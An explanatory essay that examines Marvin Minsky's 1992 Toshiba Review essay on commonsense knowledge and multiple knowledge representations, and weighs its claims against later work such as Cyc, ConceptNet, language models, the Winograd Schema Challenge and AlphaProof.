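# Marvin Minsky's 1992 essay "Future of AI Technology" and how its expectations held up

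## What did Minsky's 1992 essay say?

*Future of AI Technology* is a short essay by Marvin Minsky, an American computer scientist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared in July 1992 in *Toshiba Review*, a journal published by the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. Minsky wrote that the programs of the day could each do one narrow thing well but little else, and he gave two reasons. First, no machine had commonsense knowledge, meaning what nearly every child knows about ordinary things and people. Second, researchers kept arguing over the single best representation, the form in which a machine holds a piece of knowledge, when he thought a versatile machine would need several. He included a small table for choosing a method to suit a problem.

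### Toshiba and the Fifth Generation

Minsky had founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959. In 1990, according to The Franklin Institute, he became MIT's Toshiba Professor of Media Arts and Sciences. He won the Japan Prize the same year, and after the award he told an audience in Tokyo some of the ideas that later appeared in the essay. According to the reporter Anita Byrnes, he thought that a focus on expert systems or neural networks neglected the need for different tools for different problems, and he hoped for machines that learned common sense as children do. He also said that money from Japanese companies was hard to refuse, because they took a longer view than American funders, who were cutting back.

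The main idea was older still. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, written for the US military's research agency, described the field's most important problems as centred on "using many different kinds of knowledge in the same system". This is recognizably the same line of thought, although kinds of knowledge are not quite the same as kinds of representation.

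Japan, meanwhile, was finishing a large project based on one method, logic programming. Its trade ministry had launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reported an investment of ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and a staff of around 100 young engineers. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, wrote in *Aim of the Project* that "logical inference using knowledgebases" would be the core function of future computers. A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules that a program can use. In logic programming, the programmer writes these facts and rules as logical statements, and the machine works out what follows from them. ICOT planned to make this fast by spreading the work over many processors. The public had heard of a more ambitious goal, a machine that could "think, talk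 and respond to voice commands", as the Los Angeles Times (1989) put it.

The project held its closing conference in June 1992, a month before Minsky's essay came out. The ten-year plan was extended into an eleventh year at half the budget. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, gave budgets of ¥7.2 billion for fiscal 1991, ¥3.6 billion for 1992 and ¥1.3 billion for 1993, while the institute's staff shrank from 90 to 40. A ministry committee rated the results highly as academic work but thought them too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", but he thought this was the wrong way to judge basic research and expected the long-run effect to be large. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, described speaker after speaker at the evaluation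 workshop praising the software and urging two ministry officials to keep the institute open. Most of them thought less of the hardware, and some said spending so much on it had been a mistake.

Minsky did not mention the project, but his view that no single method works for every problem conflicted with its founding choice, and an engineer at Toshiba would probably have noticed. Yet ICOT's researchers had not kept strictly to one way of reasoning themselves. Uchida described a legal program, HELIC-II, that had one knowledge base of rules and another of past cases, each with its own reasoning engine. He considered it the most suitable program for judging the project's technology as a whole.

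### The surviving texts

The July 1992 issue is not online. ERDB-JP lists April 1995 as the first issue of *東芝レビュー* (the journal's Japanese title) available electronically, and searches in Japanese and English have found no copy of the original printing elsewhere. So it is unknown how closely the original matched the surviving English texts.

There are two copies of Minsky's essay, both from MIT. The web version has the note "Revised 95/07/10" and omits a table, although it keeps the sentence that introduces it. The plain-text version has the table but no revision date. Otherwise the wording matches, including the missing verb in "When there only a few causes". MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography* lists both files in one entry, under the name "Causal Diversity" and with the 1995 date, so the plain-text version may also be the revised text. Some sentences could in principle date from 1995 rather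 than 1992, though the argument doesn't depend on this.

### Why a chess program cannot read

Minsky began by saying he was amused that, for as long as he could remember, people had complained that AI moved quickly in its early years and had since slowed down. He answered that useful new systems for recognizing patterns and supervising processes appeared every year. He also remarked briefly that hardware was now so fast and reliable "that we can employ almost any programs we can create". The rest of the essay depends on this remark, because if machines can already run whatever people know how to write, the limit must be people's knowledge of what to write.

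He had held that view since at least 1984. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, quotes a *Fortune* article from that year in which Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that the celebrated systems of the day relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computing had merely made practical. They thought real advances would require breakthroughs in programming.

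Minsky conceded that progress had been slow in getting computers to understand ordinary language, and he used the word "string" to explain why. You can pull something with a string, but you cannot push it. You can use string to tie up a package or fly a kite, but you cannot eat it or make it into a balloon. Any young child could list a hundred such uses and non-uses in a few minutes. Computers in 1992 could store, look up and print the word, but none had this knowledge. Minsky wrote that the same was true of ten thousand other common words.

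Minsky then turned to expert systems, which most business readers of the time would have thought of as AI. An expert system applies hand-written rules to one narrow field. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, defined its purpose as "to embody the knowledge and ability" of a human expert, and his title shows that Minsky was not alone in his complaint. The builders interview the expert, write down what they hear as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and let the program chain the rules together. Muehlhauser cites R1, a program that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In Japan, JIPDEC's *人工知能の技術と市場の動向に関する調査研究報告書* (1992), a survey of AI technology and its market by a computing-industry foundation, reported that 7.5% of business establishments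 in industry had introduced expert systems.

Minsky wrote that no chess program could read text and no character-reading program could play chess. He said it was "almost impossible" to get any two different programs to cooperate, and he thought this was because no system yet had common sense.

Minsky did not distinguish between planned and unplanned cooperation among programs. Two programs can exchange data without any common sense if a programmer chooses a format for them in advance. A character reader, for example, could have passed a printed list of chess moves to a chess program this way. Minsky's claim that programs need common sense to work together makes better sense when nobody has planned the cooperation, and one program has to work out what another is for and what its output means.

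As a remedy, Minsky proposed a commonsense knowledge base, with entries on "strings, roads, tools, energy, books, houses, clothing" and everything else that most children know. He expected it to be hard to build, because much of this knowledge is so obvious that people have no words for it. Besides facts, the machine would need to know what each thing is for, so that it could pick a tool that suits a purpose. It would also need to know a good deal about human psychology, since a solution works only if people accept it. Few researchers were working on any of this. Minsky mentioned attempts in Japan and a project "at CM in the United States". "CM" is probably a slip for MCC, a research consortium that American industry had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. MCC then housed Cyc, a hand-built store of common sense.

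### The quarrel over representations

Putting knowledge into a computer requires choosing how to represent it. Minsky complained that computer scientists had "used good reasons to make bad decisions" about this. He illustrated the dispute with a conversation in which one person recommends logic, the next neural networks and the third semantic networks, each raising a fair objection to the previous suggestion. The logician then objects to semantic networks, and the argument starts over.

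To a reader in 1992, logic meant writing each fact as a formula with a fixed meaning and having the program derive new formulas by rules of proof. Suppose one formula states that string is limp and another that limp things cannot push. The program derives that string cannot push, which must be true if both formulas are. Exceptions are difficult to handle because whoever writes the formulas has to think of them beforehand, such as the fact that a string frozen stiff can push well. Minsky's second speaker objects to this inflexibility.

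A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical strengths of connections between simple units. Nobody enters the facts by hand. Instead, a training procedure runs many examples through the network, such as scanned letters with their correct names, and gradually adjusts the strengths until the answers are right. Such a network can handle a smudged letter that nobody wrote a rule for. But a person who inspects the network finds only numbers, with no labels showing which ones concern string, and the third speaker in the dispute protests that "you have to reduce everything to mere numbers".

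In a semantic network, labelled links join concepts. "String" might have a link marked "is used for" to "tying", and "handle" a link marked "is part of" to "bucket". A program answers a question by following links from one concept to the next. People can read such a network and add to it easily. But two programmers may draw the same link and mean different things by it, which is why the logician finds semantic networks "too arbitrary and undefined".

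The dispute was active when Minsky wrote. In an introduction to Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), his MIT colleague Patrick Winston described researchers who hoped that neural networks would soon overtake symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules. In Japan, JIPDEC's next report, of March 1993, described the field as undergoing something like a paradigm shift, with current topics that included learning from experience, neural computing and handling uncertainty.

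Minsky argued that no single method works well for all problems. Versatile machines were possible, he wrote, "only by using several different kinds of representations in the same system!" Different problems also need different kinds of reasoning. Much of the reasoning in computer programming can follow logic, but he thought most real-world problems call for matching patterns, drawing analogies, deciding from past examples, or reusing an explanation that worked on a similar problem.

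Minsky's students liked to ask which knowledge representation was best, and their list had grown to seven. It included scripts, which record the usual order of events in a familiar situation, and frames, which outline a familiar kind of thing and leave blanks for the details. Minsky had proposed frames himself in a 1974 memo, but he did not favor them over the others. He tried to get the students to ask instead what kinds of reasoning suit a particular problem and which combination of representations would support them.

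As a starting point, Minsky suggested counting the factors in a problem and judging how much influence each one has. The answers place the problem in a table that he called a "theory-matrix", now known as the causal diversity matrix. The table runs from few causes to many along the top and from small effects to large down the side, and each of its nine cells contains a suggested method or a verdict. For example, he put statistics and neural networks in the cell for many causes with small effects, and logic and other symbolic methods in the cell for a few causes with large effects. He introduced the table only as "a trick that might help".

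Minsky closed by comparing AI with physics. He wrote that physicists have good reason to hope for a simple, elegant "theory of everything", but that AI has to deal with a much broader "everything". AI researchers should therefore not always expect to simplify and unify what they know. They would have to learn to combine and organize a growing number of theories, and he urged them to see this as the deeper problem and stop envying physicists.

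### A forecast without dates

Minsky named the conditions for success in the essay but did not say when any of this would happen. In 1967, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in context, he had written that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and by 1992 that generation had nearly passed.

Minsky is also often credited with predicting, in *Life* magazine in 1970, that a machine with average human intelligence would arrive "in from three to eight years". The quote is poor evidence of what he thought, because he denied saying it and Muehlhauser found other plain errors in the article. According to his MIT News obituary, he said later in life that the wait would depend on how many people were "working on the right problems".

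A forecast of this kind has no deadline. It is wrong if somebody builds the versatile machine without meeting Minsky's conditions, so it matters a good deal how precisely he stated them. Six of his claims are definite enough to test.

1. Hardware is not the obstacle. Taken literally, this covers only programs that people in 1992 already knew how to write. The stronger reading, which the argument needs, is that faster computers would not supply the missing abilities.
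2. Language understanding waits for a commonsense knowledge base. Minsky wrote of "building up" this store and putting knowledge into it, but he did not say that people would have to write the entries by hand.
3. Programs cannot cooperate until they have common sense.
4. A versatile machine needs several kinds of representation in the same system. The word "only" makes this the boldest of the six, because a single versatile machine with one kind of representation would refute it. He did not say what counts as one kind, or as one system.
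5. The number of causes in a problem, and the size of each one's effect, indicate which method to use.
6. AI will have no simple unified theory like the one that physicists hope for. Minsky did leave room for unity of another sort, since he wanted "unified theories" about how to combine theories that are not themselves unified.

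## Did machines need a hand-built store of common sense?

Machines did not need a hand-built store of common sense. Language models are neural networks that pick up facts while learning to predict text. They can explain what string is good for, though nobody wrote out those facts for them one by one. Minsky's 1992 essay did not rule this out, because he never specified who or what would fill the commonsense knowledge base he wanted. But in a later article he considered collecting the knowledge from the web and gave reasons why that would fail. He was mostly wrong, although one of his reasons points to a weakness that models still have.

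### Too obvious to write down

Minsky thought that people understand a word through what they know about the thing it names, especially what the thing is for. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, Minsky (2000) added to the string example that you have to open a box before you can put string in it, and that stealing someone's string will annoy its owner. He guessed that a child knows 10,000 words, each linked to hundreds of other pieces of knowledge.

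Minsky borrowed an example from Douglas Lenat, who ran the Cyc project: "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." Anyone who hears this assumes, without being told, that Fred is a customer in a restaurant, that he wants potato chips and not wood chips, and that he expects one portion within a few minutes. In a 1998 New York Times interview, which the website Afflictor later reposted, Minsky put the total of such knowledge at "maybe 30 or 50 million things", stored according to their uses. For example, he said he could see a suitcase in the corner as something to stand on while changing a light bulb.

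Minsky argued that much of the knowledge a machine needs "has never been recorded at all", because it seemed too obvious to describe. He was answering an imagined entrepreneur who proposes to find this knowledge by searching the whole web, which by 2000 looked like a shortcut, with millions of helpers. He also thought that a machine could not learn something until it had a suitable way to represent it, and could not improve itself until it had enough common sense to choose good changes. He wrote that a simple evolutionary process might get around this in principle but would take a very long time.

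### Cyc

If nobody had recorded common-sense knowledge, people would have to start recording it. Lenat began doing so in 1984 at MCC, which is probably the "CM" in Minsky's essay. The project stayed at MCC until 1994.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave a typical entry: you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts. To store it, a staff member writes a formula in a language based on formal logic. The formula means roughly that, for any two people, the first can see the second's nose but not the second's heart. This is false in the dark and during heart surgery, so Cyc treats the formula as true by default and files it in a context, a set of shared assumptions such as that everyone present can see and the light is good. A different context, for total darkness, contains the statement that you cannot see anything. The two statements do not conflict, because Cyc must account for differences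 between the contexts' assumptions before it applies a fact from one context in the other.

Lenat's team at first attached a number to each entry to show how certain it was. They gave this up because dozens of people were making up numbers that nobody really knew. Instead, they could record that one statement was less likely than another, and the program weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion.

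The harder job was noticing what to write. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff looked through random texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In one example, a horse goes into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head belongs to the horse, because barns do not have heads. A staff member would record that horses have heads, broaden this to animals, then add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another.

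By 1995 the team had entered about a million assertions this way, which took roughly a hundred person-years. Lenat intended these to teach Cyc enough to understand text, so that from the mid-1990s it could collect much of the rest by reading and by machine learning. But Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) reported only 1.5 million assertions after 18 years, 600 person-years of work and $60 million in spending. In April 2002, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002), Lenat expected Cyc to know 100 million things within five years, about as many as a typical person. Cyc would have had to gain nearly 20 million a year, after averaging fewer than 100,000 a year until then.

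In April 2025, the essayist Yuxi Liu put Cyc's total at 30 million rules, after 2,000 person-years and $200 million. This was less than a third of Lenat's figure, 18 years after his deadline. The count is a crude measure, as Lenat himself said, because one general rule can replace a million particular ones. For example, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that occupations rarely overlap replaced a separate rule for each pair, such as surgeons and masons.

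Liu's verdict, which did not depend on the count, was that Cyc had "failed to reach intellectual maturity" and that there was still no evidence of its general intelligence. He added that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made this problem worse. The secrecy makes it harder to judge Cyc either a success or a failure. Few outsiders ever tested it. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who tested it briefly in 1994, told Stanford Magazine that Cyc's knowledge included the fact that soup came in eight-ounce quantities but not the fact that you die without food. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it.

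Cyc did have some practical use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type a question in English to find patients suitable for a study, and the system would explain each choice.

Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, based their defence of Cyc on those reasons. If asked whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc can answer yes by combining its rules that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes you happy and that happy people smile. It can also show all of its reasoning. But when Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT about *Romeo and Juliet*, it answered that Romeo kills himself at the end, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They concluded that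 trustworthy AI would need to combine the two approaches.

This is a reasonable argument for having Cyc check a language model's answers. It gives weaker support to the claim that understanding language requires a store like Cyc's, because Lenat and Marcus conceded that ChatGPT was better at conversation and that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough. Even so, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), written by more than 30 researchers, says that the goal of a comprehensive resource reminiscent of Cyc "still persists in AI".

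### Open Mind Common Sense

At the MIT Media Lab, where Minsky was a professor, Push Singh tried to get the same knowledge from the public. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, reasoned that every ordinary person has common sense but few would learn Cyc's formal language to share it. His website, Open Mind Common Sense, therefore accepted plain English. Visitors completed sentences such as "A hammer is for ________", or read that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor and then added whatever seemed obvious, such as that Bob wanted to feel better. By 2002, about 8,000 people had contributed some 400,000 pieces of knowledge. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, used a program to turn 700,000 of the site's sentences into a semantic network of 1.6 million assertions. That was roughly as many entries as Cyc's paid staff had written by 2002, although the two kinds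 of entry are not equivalent and the volunteers' sentences were much less precise.

The next step was to do without the website and mine ordinary web pages for common sense, as *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) proposed. It treated the people who wrote those pages as volunteers who had contributed such knowledge "without explicitly intending to do so". Minsky had rejected much the same idea five years earlier.

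### How a language model learns the obvious

Programmers train a language model by having a neural network read a passage up to some point and predict what comes next. The training works as it does for other neural networks, but over billions of words. Afterwards, people usually write sample answers and rate the model's own. This takes a good deal of human labour, but nobody has to list common-sense facts such as the properties of string.

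Facts that nobody states can still affect which words people use. A sentence about tying a parcel does not mention that string is flexible, but people write about winding, knotting, tangling and cutting string, and together those verbs suit only something thin and flexible. Few people would write that noses are visible and hearts are not, but many describe noses as red or crooked and hearts as beating or breaking. A network that predicts such sentences well has to capture some of these differences. Minsky asked whether anyone had recorded the knowledge, but the important question was whether a machine could infer it from what people had recorded.

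His objection was still serious, and researchers have tested a version of it. People tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what is normal, a problem researchers call reporting bias. Colour is a convenient test. If writers mention the colour of bananas mainly when they are green, a model that only learns which words appear close together will get their usual colour wrong.

Early results favoured Minsky. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded that, in learning about colour, models trained only on text "are inherently limited because of reporting bias". *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that models also trained on images did better, but that making a model larger did not help. But those models were small by later standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger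 models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. It concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone, namely those that come from words appearing near each other.

They do not overcome all of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reported that the bias makes it harder to tell likely events from unlikely but possible ones, because the unlikely ones get more attention in print. For models that learn from captioned pictures, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that more data or a bigger model did not improve some kinds of reasoning that are basic to humans, although its authors cautioned that the trend could break at much larger scales. They proposed instructing caption writers to include what they would normally leave out, which worked in small trials but cost too much for them to try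 at full scale. Like Lenat, they were in effect asking people to write down the obvious, but as training data rather than as entries in a knowledge base.

Minsky was therefore right that text leaves out the obvious, but he overestimated how much this would keep a machine from learning it. Whether his 1992 claim about language also fails depends on what counts as a knowledge base. In 1992 the term normally meant facts and rules that people could inspect and edit, and language models understand a great deal without such a store. A trained network does contain commonsense knowledge, and if that counts as a knowledge base, the claim holds, but then it means little more than that a machine has to know things before it can understand language.

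### From pronouns to the car wash

Minsky's string example is no longer a fair test of common sense. He gave it in print at least four times between 1992 and 2005, so a model that outputs the fact that you can't push with a string may just be reproducing what he wrote.

Lenat suggested a better test in 1995, when he explained why Cyc had to come first. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together "do not resolve such questions", but that a machine with a few facts about police and demonstrators could answer them easily.

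In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues turned pairs like this into a formal test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. They chose sentences that people find easy and tried to exclude any that a program could solve by simple word counts. At a contest in 2016 the best program got 58% right, when guessing would have given about half. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history of the test that Marcus co-wrote, reports that language models had passed 90% by 2019. These models had learned from text, with further training on similar puzzles, and did not use Cyc. Their success refutes Lenat's prediction in practice, though a high score on one type of puzzle is weak evidence of common sense in general.

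More recent failures look different because the model often has the fact but doesn't use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on everyday tasks with an unstated requirement. For example, if someone wants to wash a car at a car wash very close by, a model may recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there too. The researchers added irrelevant details, such as numbers, to draw the models into calculating. The models fell into this trap more often when a task contained more numbers, and some did so even after recognizing it. When a model had gone along with a misleading request, the researchers could often get it to state the missing fact by removing the original framing.

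A larger store of facts would not obviously fix this. Minsky had anticipated the problem better than Lenat did. His 2000 article lists ways to retrieve and apply relevant knowledge as a requirement separate from the facts themselves. In the draft chapter *Part VI. Common Sense*, Minsky (2005) has an imaginary citizen remark that people who seem to lack common sense may have the knowledge but fail to use it properly. The models that recommend walking to the car wash fit this description well.

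In a later interview recorded by Web of Stories, Minsky asked for more than the fact about string. He said that no machine understood "in any deep sense" why you can pull with a string but not push. He explained that once a string is straight it can't get longer, so the object has to follow or the string has to break. A current language model can give this explanation too, but Minsky gave no way to tell whether it understands it deeply.

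Handling string is a separate skill, which children learn with their fingers. In 2024 Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed project showed a two-armed robot tying a shoelace, a skill it had learned from demonstrations by people steering its arms remotely. As with language models, the knowledge came from examples, not from hand-written rules about how laces behave. But tying a shoelace is far short of the hundred uses of string that Minsky expected from a child.

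### Could the computers of 1992 have done it?

Minsky wrote in 1992 that hardware was fast enough for almost any program people could create. This can be checked with GPT-3, one of the models that Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues questioned about colours. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), put its training at 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. In June 1993 the first TOP500 list of supercomputers ranked a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory as the fastest in the world, at 59.7 billion operations a second on a standard test. Dividing one figure by the other gives:

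3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 5.97 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5.3 × 10¹² seconds, or about 167,000 years.

The comparison is rough because the standard test used more precise arithmetic than GPT-3 needed, and no real program runs at full speed for long. Even a model that needed a thousandth of GPT-3's computation would have taken the machine 167 years to train. There was also very little text to train on, since the web was only about a year old when the essay came out.

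Taken literally, Minsky's remark holds up, because nobody in 1992 knew how to write a program like GPT-3, but he meant more than that. In the 2005 draft he asked whether computers needed more memory or speed, and called such explanations "excuses" for the limited ways people had programmed them. Lenat similarly argued in Stanford Magazine that computers needed common sense more than they needed faster chips.

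Minsky's view made sense as far as storing the knowledge was concerned. In the 2000 article he estimated that people learn only a few megabytes a year, so everything a ten-year-old knows would have fitted on an ordinary disk. He gave much less thought to what it would take to learn it from scratch. He came closest when he remarked that a machine might, in principle, evolve its own representations if it had a very long time. Training a language model resembles evolution in that it starts without a useful representation and improves through a vast number of small changes. Faster computers cut the time this takes from many thousands of years to weeks or months, and the essay was badly wrong on this point.

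## Does a versatile machine need several kinds of representation?

Minsky was partly right that a versatile machine would contain several kinds of representation, but wrong to expect that people would build it by designing them and fitting them together. He and his students tried to build one that way, but nobody has succeeded. The most versatile machines so far are language models, each of which is a single neural network. But researchers have found such a network computing one sum in two different ways at once, and people often connect these networks to search programs, ordinary code and proof checkers.

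### Nowhere to turn

Minsky made his case most fully in the 1990 paper. He wrote that each representation works in some areas and fails in others, so a machine that relies on only one will "have no way to recover from failure".

*The Emotion Machine* (Minsky, 2005) gives the everyday example of judging how far away a cup is. You can use its apparent size, the difference between the images in your two eyes, how your eye has to focus, or your memory of where you left it. Each method can fail. Focusing works only for nearby things, some people can't compare the images in their two eyes, and size misleads you if the cup is a toy. Yet people hardly ever walk into doors, because when one method fails another usually works.

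A machine with several methods must also be able to detect when one has failed and choose another. Minsky therefore wanted managers, parts of the system that keep track of what the other parts are good for.

This is a good argument for having several representations, but it doesn't prove that a machine needs them, because one method might become so good that it rarely gets stuck. Minsky replied that neither of the leading candidates, logic and neural networks, could become that good. A logical rule applies only when its conditions match exactly, so a program that relies on logic can't use a near miss or an analogy. Neural networks handle near misses well, but he thought they had equally serious faults.

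One limitation was that a trained network "can do only what it has learned to do". To give it another task, someone would in general have to change all its connection strengths. Networks also lacked a short-term memory for holding unfinished reasoning while trying an alternative. Minsky considered opacity the worst fault, because the rest of a machine can't access knowledge that a network stores as numbers. In the 2005 draft he pointed out that if you see only the number 12, you can't tell whether it came from 5 plus 7 or 9 plus 3, or whether it counts eggs or years. He wrote that a network that stored "apple" this way might recognize an apple but couldn't reason about one.

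He expected large, uniform networks to learn more and more slowly and eventually to fail on bigger problems, though he allowed that they might fail only at sizes larger than anyone needed. He also conceded that a single huge network could "in principle" learn everything, but only through a search on the scale of evolution.

### What Minsky's circle built

In April 2002 Minsky and 19 others met on St. Thomas, in the US Virgin Islands, to discuss how to build a machine with common sense. They agreed that no single technique, such as statistics, logic or neural networks, could handle a wide enough range of problems, and that human-level intelligence would need a design that supported many ways to represent, acquire and apply knowledge. Some doubted that Minsky's design needed so many layers. He replied that while theories still explained so little, researchers should add parts to them rather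 than remove parts. Many of those present had made their careers in symbolic AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that the view was right.

*Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) described a design from the MIT Media Lab for a system of perhaps millions of small programs called agents, only some of which would be active at a time. Each set of active agents amounted to a "way to think", such as reasoning by analogy or planning a route. Agents called critics would detect when the current way was failing, and others called selectors would switch on a different one.

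To avoid starting again after each switch, the system would keep several representations of the same situation up to date together. Minsky called this "panalogy", short for parallel analogy. For example, a robot planning a route on a map might find that it passes a talkative robot. The panalogy would copy this fact to a set of rules about social life, which would predict a delay, and the robot could look for another path. Singh and colleagues illustrated the design with a storyboard of two robots building a tower, but they reported no results from a working system.

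The working system came a year later in *EM-ONE* (Singh, 2005), a doctoral thesis that Minsky supervised. Two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink, build a table. Green cannot attach a leg alone and calls for help. Pink assumes that Green is taking the table apart and starts to remove another leg. Green works out that Pink did not see the first attempt and repeats it while Pink watches. Pink then understands and holds the table up.

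Singh had written most of this impressive story into the program. He divided it into ten scenes, each with its own network of critics, and wrote the critics and their background knowledge for this one scenario. He also entered each scene's starting state and passed the robots' chosen actions to the simulator by hand. The program had three of the six planned layers.

Above all, Singh's system did not test Minsky's claim, because all its knowledge about the world was in one format, short stories written as structured descriptions, and it used no neural networks or statistics. Singh called the missing panalogies "perhaps the most glaring omission". He planned to add them in a successor, but he died in 2006.

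The thesis also suggests why hand-built variety is hard to achieve. Erik Mueller, another of the St. Thomas participants, had written a story-understanding program called ThoughtTreasure, which used several representations and several methods of inference. Singh reported that as Mueller added more of them, the program became too difficult to understand or improve. In an earlier article, *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), Singh noted that few people had tried to implement much of the theory behind Minsky's view, whereas Soar, a rival design built from as few mechanisms as possible, had gone through a series of versions. Minsky's side therefore never produced the machine that would have supported his claim, although the lack of attempts doesn't prove that the approach would have failed.

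### One network that reads and plays chess

A single model can now both read text and play chess, which no program could do when Minsky wrote his essay. In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models, which had to play without help from chess programs. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0. It can also read a photographed page and discuss its contents.

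Its chess was poor by the standards of specialized programs. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated its rating at about 1,200, roughly the level of a casual player. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a general model released in 2025, did much better at reading. It scored 96.4 out of 100 on DocVQA, a test with questions about scanned documents on which people score about 98.

A network can play far better chess if it does nothing else. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on ten million games, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It chose its moves without looking ahead. However, it learned from the judgments of Stockfish, a program that does look ahead, so a second method, search, contributed to its skill during training. Stockfish itself has combined search with a small neural network since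 2020.

Language models also disprove Minsky's claim that a trained network can do only one kind of thing. GPT-3, for example, could switch from translating to answering questions when a user typed a different request, without any change to its connection strengths. It was arguably still doing the only thing it had learned, continuing a text, but so many tasks take that form that this is hardly a limit.

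Minsky's point about short-term memory held up better. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model a set of school arithmetic problems. PaLM solved 18% of them when the examples in the prompt contained only answers, and 57% when the examples included the working and PaLM wrote out its own working too. The network needed somewhere to keep intermediate results, as Minsky had said, but it could use the text it was writing and needed no new machinery.

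### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against Minsky's approach is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the Canadian computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if the computer they have now is the one they will always have. On a fixed machine, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those with built-in knowledge.

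Sutton gave chess as one example. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human knowledge of the game, and he recalled their dismay when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Like Minsky, Sutton thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. But Minsky wanted engineers to build that complexity part by part, while Sutton wanted them to build only methods that could discover it.

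The Media Lab's experience and the success of language models both support Sutton. But his lesson does not imply that one representation is enough, since he recommended both search and learning, and a system can use both. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still put a great deal of knowledge into the design of a network. For example, image-recognition networks are often built on the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. His objection is fair, but building in such an assumption is very different from designing separate representations for space, people and goals.

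### A network and a proof checker

Mathematics provides the clearest case of two very different representations working together. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network with Lean, a program that checks proofs by the rules of formal logic. At the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved.

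People first translated each contest problem into Lean's language. Lean keeps a record of what the proof may assume and what remains to be shown. The network takes this record as input and proposes a next step. Suppose the task is to show that a formula holds for every whole number from 1 upwards, and the network proposes induction. Lean accepts this and replaces the goal with two smaller ones, which are to show that the formula holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. Lean rejects any proposed step that breaks the rules.

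Many legal steps lead nowhere, so a search program keeps a tree of partial proofs and extends the branches that the network scores as promising. When no goals remain, the proof is complete, and Lean has already checked every step. AlphaProof had learned by attempting a huge number of problems in this way and training on the proofs that passed. On the hardest contest problems, it also practised on variations of each problem and took up to three days.

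This is close to what Minsky asked for in 1990. The network suggests where to look for a proof, which Lean can't do, but its suggestions may be wrong, so Lean checks each step and can guarantee the finished proof. When a step fails, the system tries another branch.

A year later, however, two systems did better without Lean. At the 2025 Olympiad, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. AI systems can therefore find difficult proofs without a logical checker. A checker is still valuable for confirming that proofs are right, because people had to mark the 2025 proofs, while Lean had checked AlphaProof's automatically.

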